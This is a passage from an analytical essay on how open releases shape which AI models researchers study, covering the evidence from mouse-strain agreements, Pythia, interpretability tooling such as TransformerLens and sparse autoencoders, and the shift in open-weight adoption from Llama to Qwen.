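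Murray and colleagues also tried to separate basic from applied research by using the journals of the citing papers. Citations to Cre-lox papers rose by 108% in basic journals and hardly changed in applied ones, while the increase for Onco mice was entirely in applied journals. The 108% rise is hard to reconcile with a total increase of 32%, since basic journals supply more than half of the classified citations in the full sample. There were only 52 Cre-lox mice, so the direction of the change is probably more reliable than its size.

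These figures come from a draft. The published version by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) reaches the same broad conclusions about new researchers and more diverse research. It also finds that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, contrary to the worry that scientists would stop making research tools if they had to share them.

The study counts citations, which don't prove that anyone used the mouse, though it is hard to see why authors would change their citing habits at just the right moment if their research hadn't changed. The extra work may also have replaced work on other mice. That would hardly affect the estimate, because the comparison group is so large that losing all the additional citations would have reduced its total by only 2% or 3%. But it means we can't tell from the study whether biologists did more research in total or moved from one mouse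 to another.

Biologists used the same mice to study more questions. The study doesn't show that they used a wider range of mice, and they may have used a narrower one. Likewise, a popular model release might lead to research on many new questions while concentrating that research on fewer models.

### Living libraries

In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) studied biological resource centres, a more ordinary way of opening up materials. These centres store research materials and send them to scientists who ask. They also certify what they hold, so scientists can be more confident that they are getting the right sample.

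Papers whose materials are in these collections get more citations, but that may be because scientists deposit their most useful materials. Furman and Stern therefore studied materials that reached a collection well after the original paper came out, often for reasons unrelated to the materials' quality. They compared citations to each paper before and after the deposit, using other papers to account for how citations normally rise and fall with age.

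Furman and Stern found that the gap arose partly because the deposited materials were different to begin with, and partly because depositing them led to more research. In an early draft from 2002, they estimated that deposit increased the citation rate by 81%. This is much larger than the 24% for mice, possibly because the collections certify materials as well as provide access to them. The selection effect also matters for AI, because it confirms in another field that a raw comparison between released and unreleased materials overstates the effect of release.

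### From mice to models

The evidence we have seen so far on language models doesn't have this structure. Dunivin attributes GPT's early dominance to its first-mover advantage and cites Arthur, but doesn't test that explanation. In 2023 GPT was also the best model available for most purposes, which would have made it popular even if nobody cared what others were using. Its weights were closed, so a model can become the default without an open release.

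To repeat the mouse study for AI, one would need a model that researchers knew about for some time before they could get its weights. GPT-2 is a possible case. OpenAI described it in February 2019 but withheld the weights of the largest version until November, so one could compare its citations before and after that release with those of models that stayed closed. But nine months is a short time to establish a trend, and OpenAI released smaller versions along the way. The first Llama would be even harder to study this way because its weights leaked about a week after Meta announced it. Programming libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch have almost no earlier period for comparison, because few people outside the companies had worked with them before they became public.

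The comparison with mice is fair in some ways. A mouse strain and a trained model are both expensive to make and fairly cheap to copy, and both can serve purposes their makers never thought of. Academics choose their own projects in both fields. Releases therefore seem likely to cause some research that would not otherwise have happened, some of it by new people with new questions.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI releases. A biologist who wanted to switch off a gene in one tissue had few good alternatives to a Cre-lox mouse, but a researcher who can't get one transformer can usually download another of similar quality. Releasing one more open-weight transformer may therefore have almost no effect on the total amount of research, even if thousands of papers use it. The mouse result is a better guide to releases that provide something scarce, such as a full set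 of checkpoints or the training data in the exact order it was used.

In the mouse case, the effect was still growing seven years after the first agreement, but few language models remain in common use that long. A release may not have time to build up the same feedback unless its tools and methods also work on later models.

Even a 24% increase would not set a default. If 2% of interpretability papers studied some unusual architecture, that increase would raise the share to about 2.5%. In Arthur's model, a small gain can decide the outcome when neither design has much of a lead, but it makes little difference against an established design.

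The biggest problem is that biologists already wanted the mice. They had complained about DuPont's terms for eight years, and some had broken them. The agreements removed a barrier to using the mice, but a group that releases an unfamiliar architecture for safety reasons may be offering something that hardly anyone has asked for. Neither biology study measures the effect of a release like that.

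## How did Pythia and interpretability tools decide what was studied?

When EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023, some researchers already wanted something like it, as biologists had with the altered mice. Biderman and colleagues mention that, in an earlier study of how models memorise text, the researchers remarked several times that no suitable set of models existed. They had used GPT-Neo, an older EleutherAI suite, although its models were trained on slightly different data in different orders. Pythia allowed experiments that no earlier public suite did.

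Interpretability tools also make a few models much easier to examine than the rest, which gives researchers a reason to stay with those few.

### What Pythia provided

Pythia has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. It trained all the models in each set on the same text in the same order. Each of the 143,000 training steps used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion tokens.

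EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of every Pythia model: one before training began, ten at steps that doubled from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Among the other well-known suites that Biderman and colleagues compared, GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints, with 30, and Meta's OPT had two. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the data loader, the program that feeds text to a model during training. Researchers can use it to look up the exact passages a model was trained on at step 60,000, for example, and to check which text had or hadn't been used by then.

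Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. Other developers had reported that running a block's attention and feed-forward parts in parallel speeds up training but harms models with fewer than about six billion parameters. EleutherAI ran them in parallel at every size to keep the models comparable, and the small ones still performed as well as OPT models of the same size. EleutherAI also gave each model separate input and output embedding tables, because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

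Pythia's developers otherwise stayed close to common practice because they wanted other researchers to use the models as a baseline. That is sensible for a scientific instrument, but it means Pythia gave researchers a new model family while keeping them on the standard architecture.

### Experiments that Pythia made possible

Pythia's exact record of training order let Biderman and colleagues test an intuition about memorisation. Several of them expected a model to memorise more of the text it is trained on late, because it has less time to absorb that text into everything else it has learned. If so, developers could make a model less likely to reproduce private text by placing that text early in training.

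They took every passage in the training data, gave the model its first 32 tokens, and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. Then they counted the memorised passages in successive batches. If order makes no difference, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern for independent events that happen at a steady rate:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!

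Here *k* is the number of memorised passages in a batch and λ is the average number per batch. If λ were 2, about 14% of batches should contain none. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this pattern closely, so moving text earlier or later in training doesn't seem to reduce memorisation. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting sensitive text at the beginning, because developers could then notice before training finished that a model had memorised it. They judged the fit from a plot, so they could have missed a slight trend.

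Earlier researchers had found that models do better on sums with numbers that appear often in their training text, but nobody had shown when in training this begins. Having models of every size trained on the same data helped Biderman and colleagues study this question. They asked the models to add a number from 0 to 99 to a number from 1 to 50, then compared the average accuracy for each first number with how often that number had appeared in the training text up to that checkpoint.

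Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to add common numbers more accurately than rare ones after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly didn't show this difference, partly because they got too few sums right for it to appear. Those with fewer than a billion parameters rarely got a sum right even after seeing 16 worked examples.

Biderman and colleagues measured the effect of their pronoun experiment partly with WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model predicts for a given occupation. Switching the pronouns in the last 7% of training moved the 6.9-billion-parameter model from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. The rerun otherwise used the same text in the same order, so the pronouns were the only difference.

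All of these results depend on a single training run for each model, and another run might have given different results. To find out how much runs vary, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more versions at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for *PolyPythias*. Each version had a different random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The 45 new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints.

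Of the 50 runs now available at these sizes, only two stood out as unusual, both with 410 million parameters. The others reached similar scores within each size, but they often disagreed about individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25%, two runs would give the same answer to only 62.5% of questions.

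Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used the extra seeds to ask whether the same mechanism develops in the same way each time. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own way. Trott looked for heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one, and scored each head *h* on a sentence of *n* tokens as

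*R*ₕ = (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σ *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*,

where *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token *i* to the token before it. A head that attended to nothing else would score close to 1.

Trott measured this at 16 checkpoints for nine seeds at each of four model sizes, using sentences from ten short stories, and ran the whole study on a 2022 Mac laptop. Such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, and larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, so someone who had studied only one run might have reported the layer as a fixed property of the model. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

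### Why researchers still use Pythia

Researchers who need checkpoints can now choose models far more capable than Pythia, such as OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Hugging Face also publishes data and intermediate checkpoints for its small SmolLM models. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes its experiments as they run, including the ones that fail.

None of these families has Pythia's controlled design. The smallest OLMo 2 model has about a billion parameters, and Ai2 changes the data mix late in training to produce a better model. That makes it harder to tell whether a change in the model came from more training or from different text. These families also don't come with ten matched runs at each of several sizes. Trott names OLMo 2 as another option for studying how mechanisms develop, but acknowledges that most models have neither public checkpoints nor multiple seeds.

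Pythia's age still limits what researchers can study with it. EleutherAI trained its models on 300 billion tokens, while current models are trained on trillions. The training passages were 2,048 tokens long, so the models are little use for research on long documents. EleutherAI also didn't train them for conversation or step-by-step reasoning, so researchers can't use them to study how a chatbot learns to refuse a request.

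The Pythia versions with the most seeds are also the weakest. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they had limited computing power, and none of their models did better than guessing on four of the eight standard tests. Researchers can choose between ten runs of a model that can do very little and one run of a somewhat more capable model. In either case, they have to ask whether their findings hold for newer models.

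*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark meant to standardise comparisons of interpretability methods, also omits Pythia. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, chosen partly because they are prominent in interpretability research. Age alone can't explain Pythia's absence, since GPT-2 Small dates from 2019. GPT-2 Small answered only 6% of the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions correctly, but so many researchers have examined it that it remains a useful point of comparison.

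### What it takes to support a new architecture

Many interpretability researchers use TransformerLens, a free software library that Neel Nanda created for reading and changing a model's activations. It gives corresponding parts of different models the same names, so code for recording attention in GPT-2 also works on Llama. According to public comments on the funding site Manifund, over 500 public code repositories depend on it, including some from the safety organisations METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

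The first two versions did this by forcing every model into a single implementation of the transformer. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, developers had to rewrite an architecture's computation inside the library to add it, and any difference from the original could introduce errors. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding models the "single biggest pain point" of those versions. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families at its release.

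A small sum helped to change this. The request on Manifund was for $10,000 to pay the lead developer for two months and $3,000 for a colleague, with a larger goal of $30,000. The work took more than a year, so the full cost was higher. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. It leaves a model's original Hugging Face code in place and connects to it through an adapter, which is code that identifies each part of the model for the library.

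TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* explains how to write an adapter. The developer first reads the model's source code and notes every difference from the nearest supported architecture. They then write a map from the library's standard names to the model's parts, and rules for rearranging the weights where the library and the model store them differently. After registering the adapter and writing tests, the developer runs both the original and the wrapped model on up to five small versions of the model and compares their activations.

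Most of this work is already done for a model that closely resembles a supported one. According to the guide, developers should start from the Llama adapter for models that resemble Llama, Mistral, Qwen2, Gemma or OLMo. TransformerLens' module for Olmo 3 reuses the one for OLMo 2 because the two models have the same components.

Adding a model to TransformerLens takes more work when its architecture is very different. According to a comment in the library's adapter code, state-space models such as Mamba lack the transformer-shaped parts that the standard side-by-side checks assume, so a developer has to verify them another way. Larson describes the first Mamba and hybrid adapters as "rough, proof-of-concept implementations". The library is therefore easiest to extend to the models most like those researchers already study.

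AI may be making this less of a problem. A copy of the project's code on GitCode shows that developers have since worked on support for Falcon Mamba and IBM's hybrid Bamba, and lists Claude Fable 5 as a co-author of some of the changes. The Falcon Mamba adapter could reuse nearly all of the existing Mamba adapter, so an unusual architecture also takes less work to support once someone has added a similar one. Larson is building a tool that would have Claude draft new adapters automatically.

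Researchers can also use nnsight, a library that works with most Hugging Face models without a separate adapter for each. But with either library, researchers still have to work out what the activations mean. Someone examining a new architecture may find nothing obvious to apply the usual methods to, since those methods were developed on transformers.

### Ready-made autoencoders

Each sparse autoencoder covers only one place in one model, so examining a whole model can take hundreds of them. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders on Gemma 2 and released them to outside researchers, few of whom could have trained so many themselves. The autoencoders cover every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. In each fully covered layer, they cover the attention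 output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its results. Including variants that use more or fewer active features, the release contains over 2,000 autoencoders.

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. A common estimate for GPT-3's training is 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so a fifth is about 6 × 10²². An H100 processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly 44,000 hours for that, which would cost nearly $90,000 at $2 an hour. The conversion is rough because the team used Google's own processors.

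Storage was a less familiar problem. The team ran text through Gemma and saved its activations, on which it then trained the autoencoders. In the 9-billion-parameter model, an activation in the residual stream is a list of 3,584 numbers of four bytes each. For 8 billion tokens, one place in one layer therefore needs

8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

The whole project took up about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of storage. Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations because they wanted to train several autoencoders on them, and they calculated that producing them again would cost more than storing them. Training a single autoencoder at full speed also required reading more than a gigabyte of data per second, so they built shared servers to supply many training jobs at once. A university group might raise $90,000 for processors, but would probably struggle to find the storage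 and the engineers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists autoencoders for every layer of the base and chat versions of each size. The chat versions matter for safety research because only they have learned to hold conversations and refuse requests.

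Suppose a student wants to know which features become active when a model refuses to answer. For Gemma 3, the student can download existing autoencoders and look up their features on Neuronpedia, a website that shows examples of text on which each feature is active. If the model had no autoencoders, the student would first have to train some and work out what their features represent. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used the existing Gemma 3 autoencoders, which are called Gemma Scope 2.

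Researchers can still train their own autoencoders on a small scale, though this is harder than using ready-made ones. For *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained autoencoders on selected layers of two small Qwen3 models, mostly using a standard library's default settings. Ready-made autoencoders matter more when a project needs every layer, for instance to follow a computation through the whole model.

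A set of autoencoders attracts researchers much as earlier adopters do in Arthur's model, except that one sponsor can provide the whole set at once. Releasing such a set is probably the most practical way for a safety-motivated group to attract interpretability research to a particular model, as long as researchers still want autoencoders.

On their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better at isolating a chosen concept than the individual numbers in the model's activations, while a method that learns from labelled examples did best. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders by the time it released Gemma Scope 2, although it still hoped the tools would be useful. Newcomers will keep learning the technique, because ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety, planned to switch its exercises from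 the first Gemma Scope to the second.

### Circuit tracing

Gemma Scope also influenced which models other tools could handle. In early 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace how its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at an answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that does this for open-weight models.

The method uses transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward part of the model from that part's input, using a few active features. For a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the library calculates how strongly each active feature and input token directly affects every later feature and the model's possible answers. It also records the transcoders' errors. The resulting graph may show, for example, a path from "France" to "Paris". A researcher can test the path by changing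 the strength of one feature and seeing whether the answer changes.

The library can only trace models for which someone has trained transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, the library first supported Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama, and later added Qwen3-4B. The Gemma transcoders came from Google DeepMind, which had included one set in Gemma Scope. The PyPI page *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* now also lists other sizes of Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and all of Gemma 3, and every model on its list is a transformer.

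Some of these models are easier to use than others. By default the library runs on TransformerLens, which is fast and uses little memory. Gemma 3 requires nnsight instead, and the library's developers warn that this option is slower, uses more memory and is still experimental. Gemma 2 2B is old and small, but a newcomer can start working with it in minutes. It runs on the free processors Google offers through Colab, and Neuronpedia lets people trace it and change the strength of its features in a web browser without installing anything.

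### When the most popular family gets its own tools

Until 2026, Qwen had much less of this support than Gemma. In May of that year, the Qwen Team at Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which provides two autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, or 544 in total. Two of the seven models use a mixture of experts.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
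| Released | August 2024 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and part of 27B | Gemma 3: five sizes, 270M to 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B |
| Places examined in a layer | Three | Three, plus transcoders | Residual stream only |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | All | The 27B model only |

The Qwen Team wants developers to use autoencoders while building models as well as for research. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a feature strongly active for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got a fully English answer. It also used such features during further training to make this mistake less common.

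A month later, another group at Alibaba released a set of sparse autoencoders for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). They still described open autoencoders as limited in supply and expensive to train.

Nobody seems to have published counts of the papers that use each of these releases, which would show how much ready-made tools influence researchers. The available evidence suggests that the effect is mostly confined to interpretability. Gemma has had the best tools since 2024, but it is far behind Qwen in Dunivin's data for early 2026, when most of Qwen's autoencoders were still missing or had only just been released. So in research generally, the tools came after the model was already popular.

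In interpretability, older and better-supported models have been harder to displace. Mueller and colleagues noted in 2025 that few people in the field had studied Qwen 2.5 extensively. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, August 2026) introduced software for interpretability experiments and demonstrated it by reproducing published results on GPT-2 and Llama 2 and trying out a feature from Gemma Scope on Gemma 2.

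Better support for Qwen could also change which architecture researchers study. In Qwen3.5, three of every four layers replace ordinary attention with a linear form whose memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. Qwen-Scope works on these models because they still have a residual stream, and TransformerLens lists them as supported. Trott's method would be harder to apply, since the linear layers don't produce the usual table of which tokens attend to which. Researchers who pick Qwen3.5 because it is popular and has good tools will be studying a hybrid architecture, even if they didn't intend to.

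## Why did researchers move from Llama to Qwen?

Interpretability researchers tend to stay with models that have good tools, but in other areas people can quickly switch away from a popular model family. In the second half of 2024, people adapted Meta's Llama more often than any other family of open-weight models. By May 2025, they were adapting Alibaba's Qwen more often, even though Llama had a head start, plenty of software and an owner that openly wanted it to become the standard.

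### How Llama became the default

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced the first LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. Academics, public bodies and company laboratories had to apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Meta (2023) argued that limited access to large language models had kept researchers from understanding how they work, and that smaller models would suit people without large computing facilities.

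These controls lasted about a week. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that someone had posted the model on the message board 4chan, and that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests. According to Fortune (2023), Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak. The licence hadn't changed, but anyone could now get the weights without applying.

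Programmers soon had LLaMA running on modest machines. Willison logged their progress in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 11 March the free program llama.cpp ran a compressed version of the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, at ten seconds per token. Two days later it ran on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and the day after that it ran on an older phone at one second per token.

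Also on 13 March, a team at Stanford University released Alpaca, a LLaMA derivative aimed at academics. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) wrote that models that follow instructions had been difficult to study because no easily accessible one came close to OpenAI's. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to expand 175 tasks written by people into 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They acknowledged that the test was small, but it suggested that a university group could afford to make such a model if it started from LLaMA.

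In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which it told investors was available for both research and commercial use. The French company Mistral released its first model that September, and by December 57% of new derivatives on Hugging Face used a Mistral model, according to Lambert and Brand. Meta regained the lead with Llama 3 and 3.1, released in April and July 2024. Fortune (2024) judged that Llama had by then mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy.

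### What Meta hoped to gain

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has often explained to investors why it gives models away. In April 2023, he said that Meta doesn't sell cloud computing and so has little reason to keep its infrastructure secret (Rev, *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). He said it is "way better if the industry standardizes on the basic tools that we're using", because Meta can then use other people's improvements. His example was Open Compute, through which Meta shares designs for data-centre hardware. Wider use of those designs had also made the equipment cheaper.

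On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2023, Meta (2024) repeated that "open source software often becomes an industry standard". When other companies build on Meta's software, Meta can more easily bring new ideas into its own products. Developers and researchers also like to work on systems that many people will use, which helps Meta recruit them. Lambert describes this kind of motive as wanting to "commoditize their complements", meaning that a company profits when the things people use alongside its product become cheap.

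Fortune (2024) reported that Meta also hoped to control the platform others were building on and eventually find a way to make money from it. Zuckerberg said in July 2024 that Meta's models would have to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*.

### How the lead changed hands

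Llama peaked a month later, with 44% of new derivatives. By February 2026 its share had fallen to 11%, while Qwen's had risen from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, which may have raised the 69% figure, but Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 40% or more from May 2025 onwards. They identify Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, as the pivotal model.

Total downloads changed more slowly than derivatives. Llama's download lead was largest in early 2025, and Qwen passed Llama that September, with 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million. Llama's share of derivatives had peaked thirteen months earlier.

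Many people kept using Llama. It gained another 152 million downloads by March 2026, almost a third of its total, even though Meta released no new version in that time. Some of this growth may be artificial, because Lambert and Brand filtered sudden spikes out of the older data but not the newer data.

### Small models and frequent releases

Since models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads, Qwen might have won simply by offering more of them. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of May 2026. Adding up each family's entries gives these totals:

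| Parameters | Qwen downloads | Llama downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 186 million | None in the top ten |
| 1–5 billion | 681 million | 163 million |
| 7–9 billion | 292 million | 268 million |
| 10–50 billion | 111 million | 33 million |
| 50–100 billion | 28 million | 48 million |

About 90% of Qwen's lead over Llama in downloads comes from models with 5 billion parameters or fewer. In the 7–9 billion class, which includes many of the models academics use, the two families have nearly equal downloads, and the most downloaded model is still Llama 3.1 8B. Small models also get the most automated downloads, so part of Qwen's lead may be unrelated to research.

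The availability of small models doesn't by itself explain the move to Qwen. Meta released Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in September 2024, the same month as Qwen2.5. Google's Gemma 3 comes in sizes as small as 270 million parameters, yet Gemma's share of new derivatives has stayed at about 10%.

Alibaba also updates its models often. It followed Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 in April 2025, revised versions of Qwen3 that summer and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Each release gives researchers a reason to look at the family again, and a paper on last year's model can seem dated. But frequent releases probably help only when the new models are good enough to make people switch. Mistral kept releasing models too, and Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 after eight months, yet neither grew much.

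### Licences

Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell what they download as long as they keep the notice. Meta wrote its own licences for Llama. In July 2023, according to Entrepreneur, the Open Source Initiative objected that Llama 2 wasn't open source because Meta restricted its use. Llama 4's licence requires products that use the model to display "Built with Llama" and derivative models to include "Llama" in their names.

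Other cases suggest that these conditions didn't drive researchers away. Mistral 7B came with an Apache licence but lost its lead to Llama 3, which didn't have one. Alibaba barred commercial use of the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but people still downloaded it 89.4 million times, the third-highest total in its class. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has an Apache licence but appears in few papers.

Lambert (2026) concludes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that licences haven't decided adoption so far, though they could in future. Academics have the least reason to care about licences, since even the original LLaMA licence allowed research, while companies that want to sell what they build have more. About half of the papers that Miller and colleagues collected had authors at companies, so licences may have had some influence on research through those authors.

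### Performance and reasoning research

*8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, attributes the success of Chinese models mainly to their being the most capable open models, and treats licences, sizes and documentation as secondary. Lambert and Brand add that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best model available. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024.

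That model was DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Few academics could run it, and its score doesn't show whether a small Qwen model was better than a small Llama model. Qwen's share of derivatives had also started to rise a few months earlier. So the Arena result is weak evidence about why researchers chose Qwen.

Another of Lambert's observations is more helpful. Western open models, Lambert reports, get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. If that is right, most users had no special preference for Chinese models, and Qwen probably became popular because it performed better at the sizes people wanted. (Researchers at Chinese institutions may be an exception, given how much more often they choose Chinese models in Dunivin's data.)

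Strong performance was not enough to make GPT-OSS suitable for some research. The larger version came close to retaking the lead for American open models, and by spring 2026 the family had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's models together. But OpenAI released only two sizes, of about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and no base version, meaning a model that has not yet been trained for conversation and reasoning. Researchers who want to study the effects of that training need a base model that fits on their hardware, and Alibaba offers several.

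This matters most for reinforcement learning, which became one of the busiest areas of academic research after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. By May 2026, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version had 24.7 million downloads and the 70-billion-parameter Llama version had 4.6 million, though their different sizes make the comparison uneven. Meta had no reasoning model until April 2026. By then, Interconnects was calling Qwen the default choice for reasoning.

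Reinforcement learning can't have started the move to Qwen, because people were already releasing derivatives of Qwen2.5 before R1 came out, but it probably strengthened Qwen's position afterwards. Once several well-known papers have used a model, the next research team has a good reason to use it too. If they use a different one, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the new method or the model.

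### The failure of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3. Critics widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta later admitted that some of the published benchmark scores came from specialised versions it never released, while the public version did worse.

Llama 4 was also too large for researchers with little hardware to run. Scout, the smaller of the two models, has 109 billion parameters, which take up 218 gigabytes at two bytes each, while Llama 3.1 8B needs 16 gigabytes. Someone who had been running Llama 3.1 8B on a single graphics card couldn't upgrade to Llama 4, but could easily switch to Qwen3 8B.

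Llama's share of derivatives had peaked eight months before Meta's poorly received release, so the reception can't explain why the decline began, though it does help explain why Llama never recovered. Most likely, Alibaba offered better models at sizes researchers could use, and Meta then stopped competing for those researchers. The available data can't separate the two effects, because Alibaba's good models came out in the same month as Meta's bad release.

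### Meta's return to open weights

For a while, Meta seemed to have given up on open models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. According to Kahn, only selected partners had API access, which made the model more closed than those Meta's rivals sold.

Meta changed course in August, releasing a smaller model called Muse Glimmer and promising to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). In a 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Competition with China was a much larger part of the case than in 2023.

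Muse Glimmer is the model most likely to interest academics. According to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), it has 30 billion parameters, runs on one consumer graphics card and comes under Apache 2.0. Meta trained it partly to imitate the outputs of Muse Spark, and compares it with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. Google has also adopted Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, so all three models now have the same licence.

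Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. It suggests running the model on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take 1,632 gigabytes, so the pair can hold only a compressed copy. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces software support for fine-tuning the model and training it with reinforcement learning, but most university groups don't have the hardware to do either.

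Muse Spark Open's licence is much stricter than Muse Glimmer's. Lambert says that products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a policy on permitted uses, and companies making more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement. The same terms cover derivatives and outputs, so it isn't clear who may train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open. Alpaca relied on model-generated training data of this kind. The licence does allow internal research, and Lambert expects many users to ignore the other terms.

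Researchers don't seem to have adopted the new models yet. In a lecture on 22 October, Lambert listed the main open-weight models used for research since 2022. The list runs from Meta's OPT through four generations of Llama, counting 3.1 separately, to Qwen3.5. It includes no Muse model. One person's list from a week after the release is weak evidence, but little else is available. Dunivin's data end in June 2026, when all of Muse was still closed, and papers that use Muse Glimmer will take months to appear.

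Meta is also returning to a more crowded market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of them. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind the best Chinese open models but well ahead of earlier American ones. If Western models do attract more users than Chinese models that perform equally well, Meta may not need to catch up completely. But to win back academics, it would probably need good models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and neither of its new releases is close to that size.

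### Families are easier to replace than architectures

Mistral's share of derivatives peaked in December 2023 and Llama's in August 2024, and Qwen was clearly ahead by May 2025. Each change took less than a year. In Arthur's model, a large enough lead keeps later adopters from choosing anything else, so the advantage of using the most popular family must have been small compared with the differences in quality.

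The Alpaca recipe, for example, was easy to move from LLaMA to Qwen because its main part, a set of 52,000 examples, works just as well with another model. A group that had used it on LLaMA could repeat the training on Qwen for perhaps another $100. In a typical script, the switch might require little more than changing the model name and adjusting a few settings.

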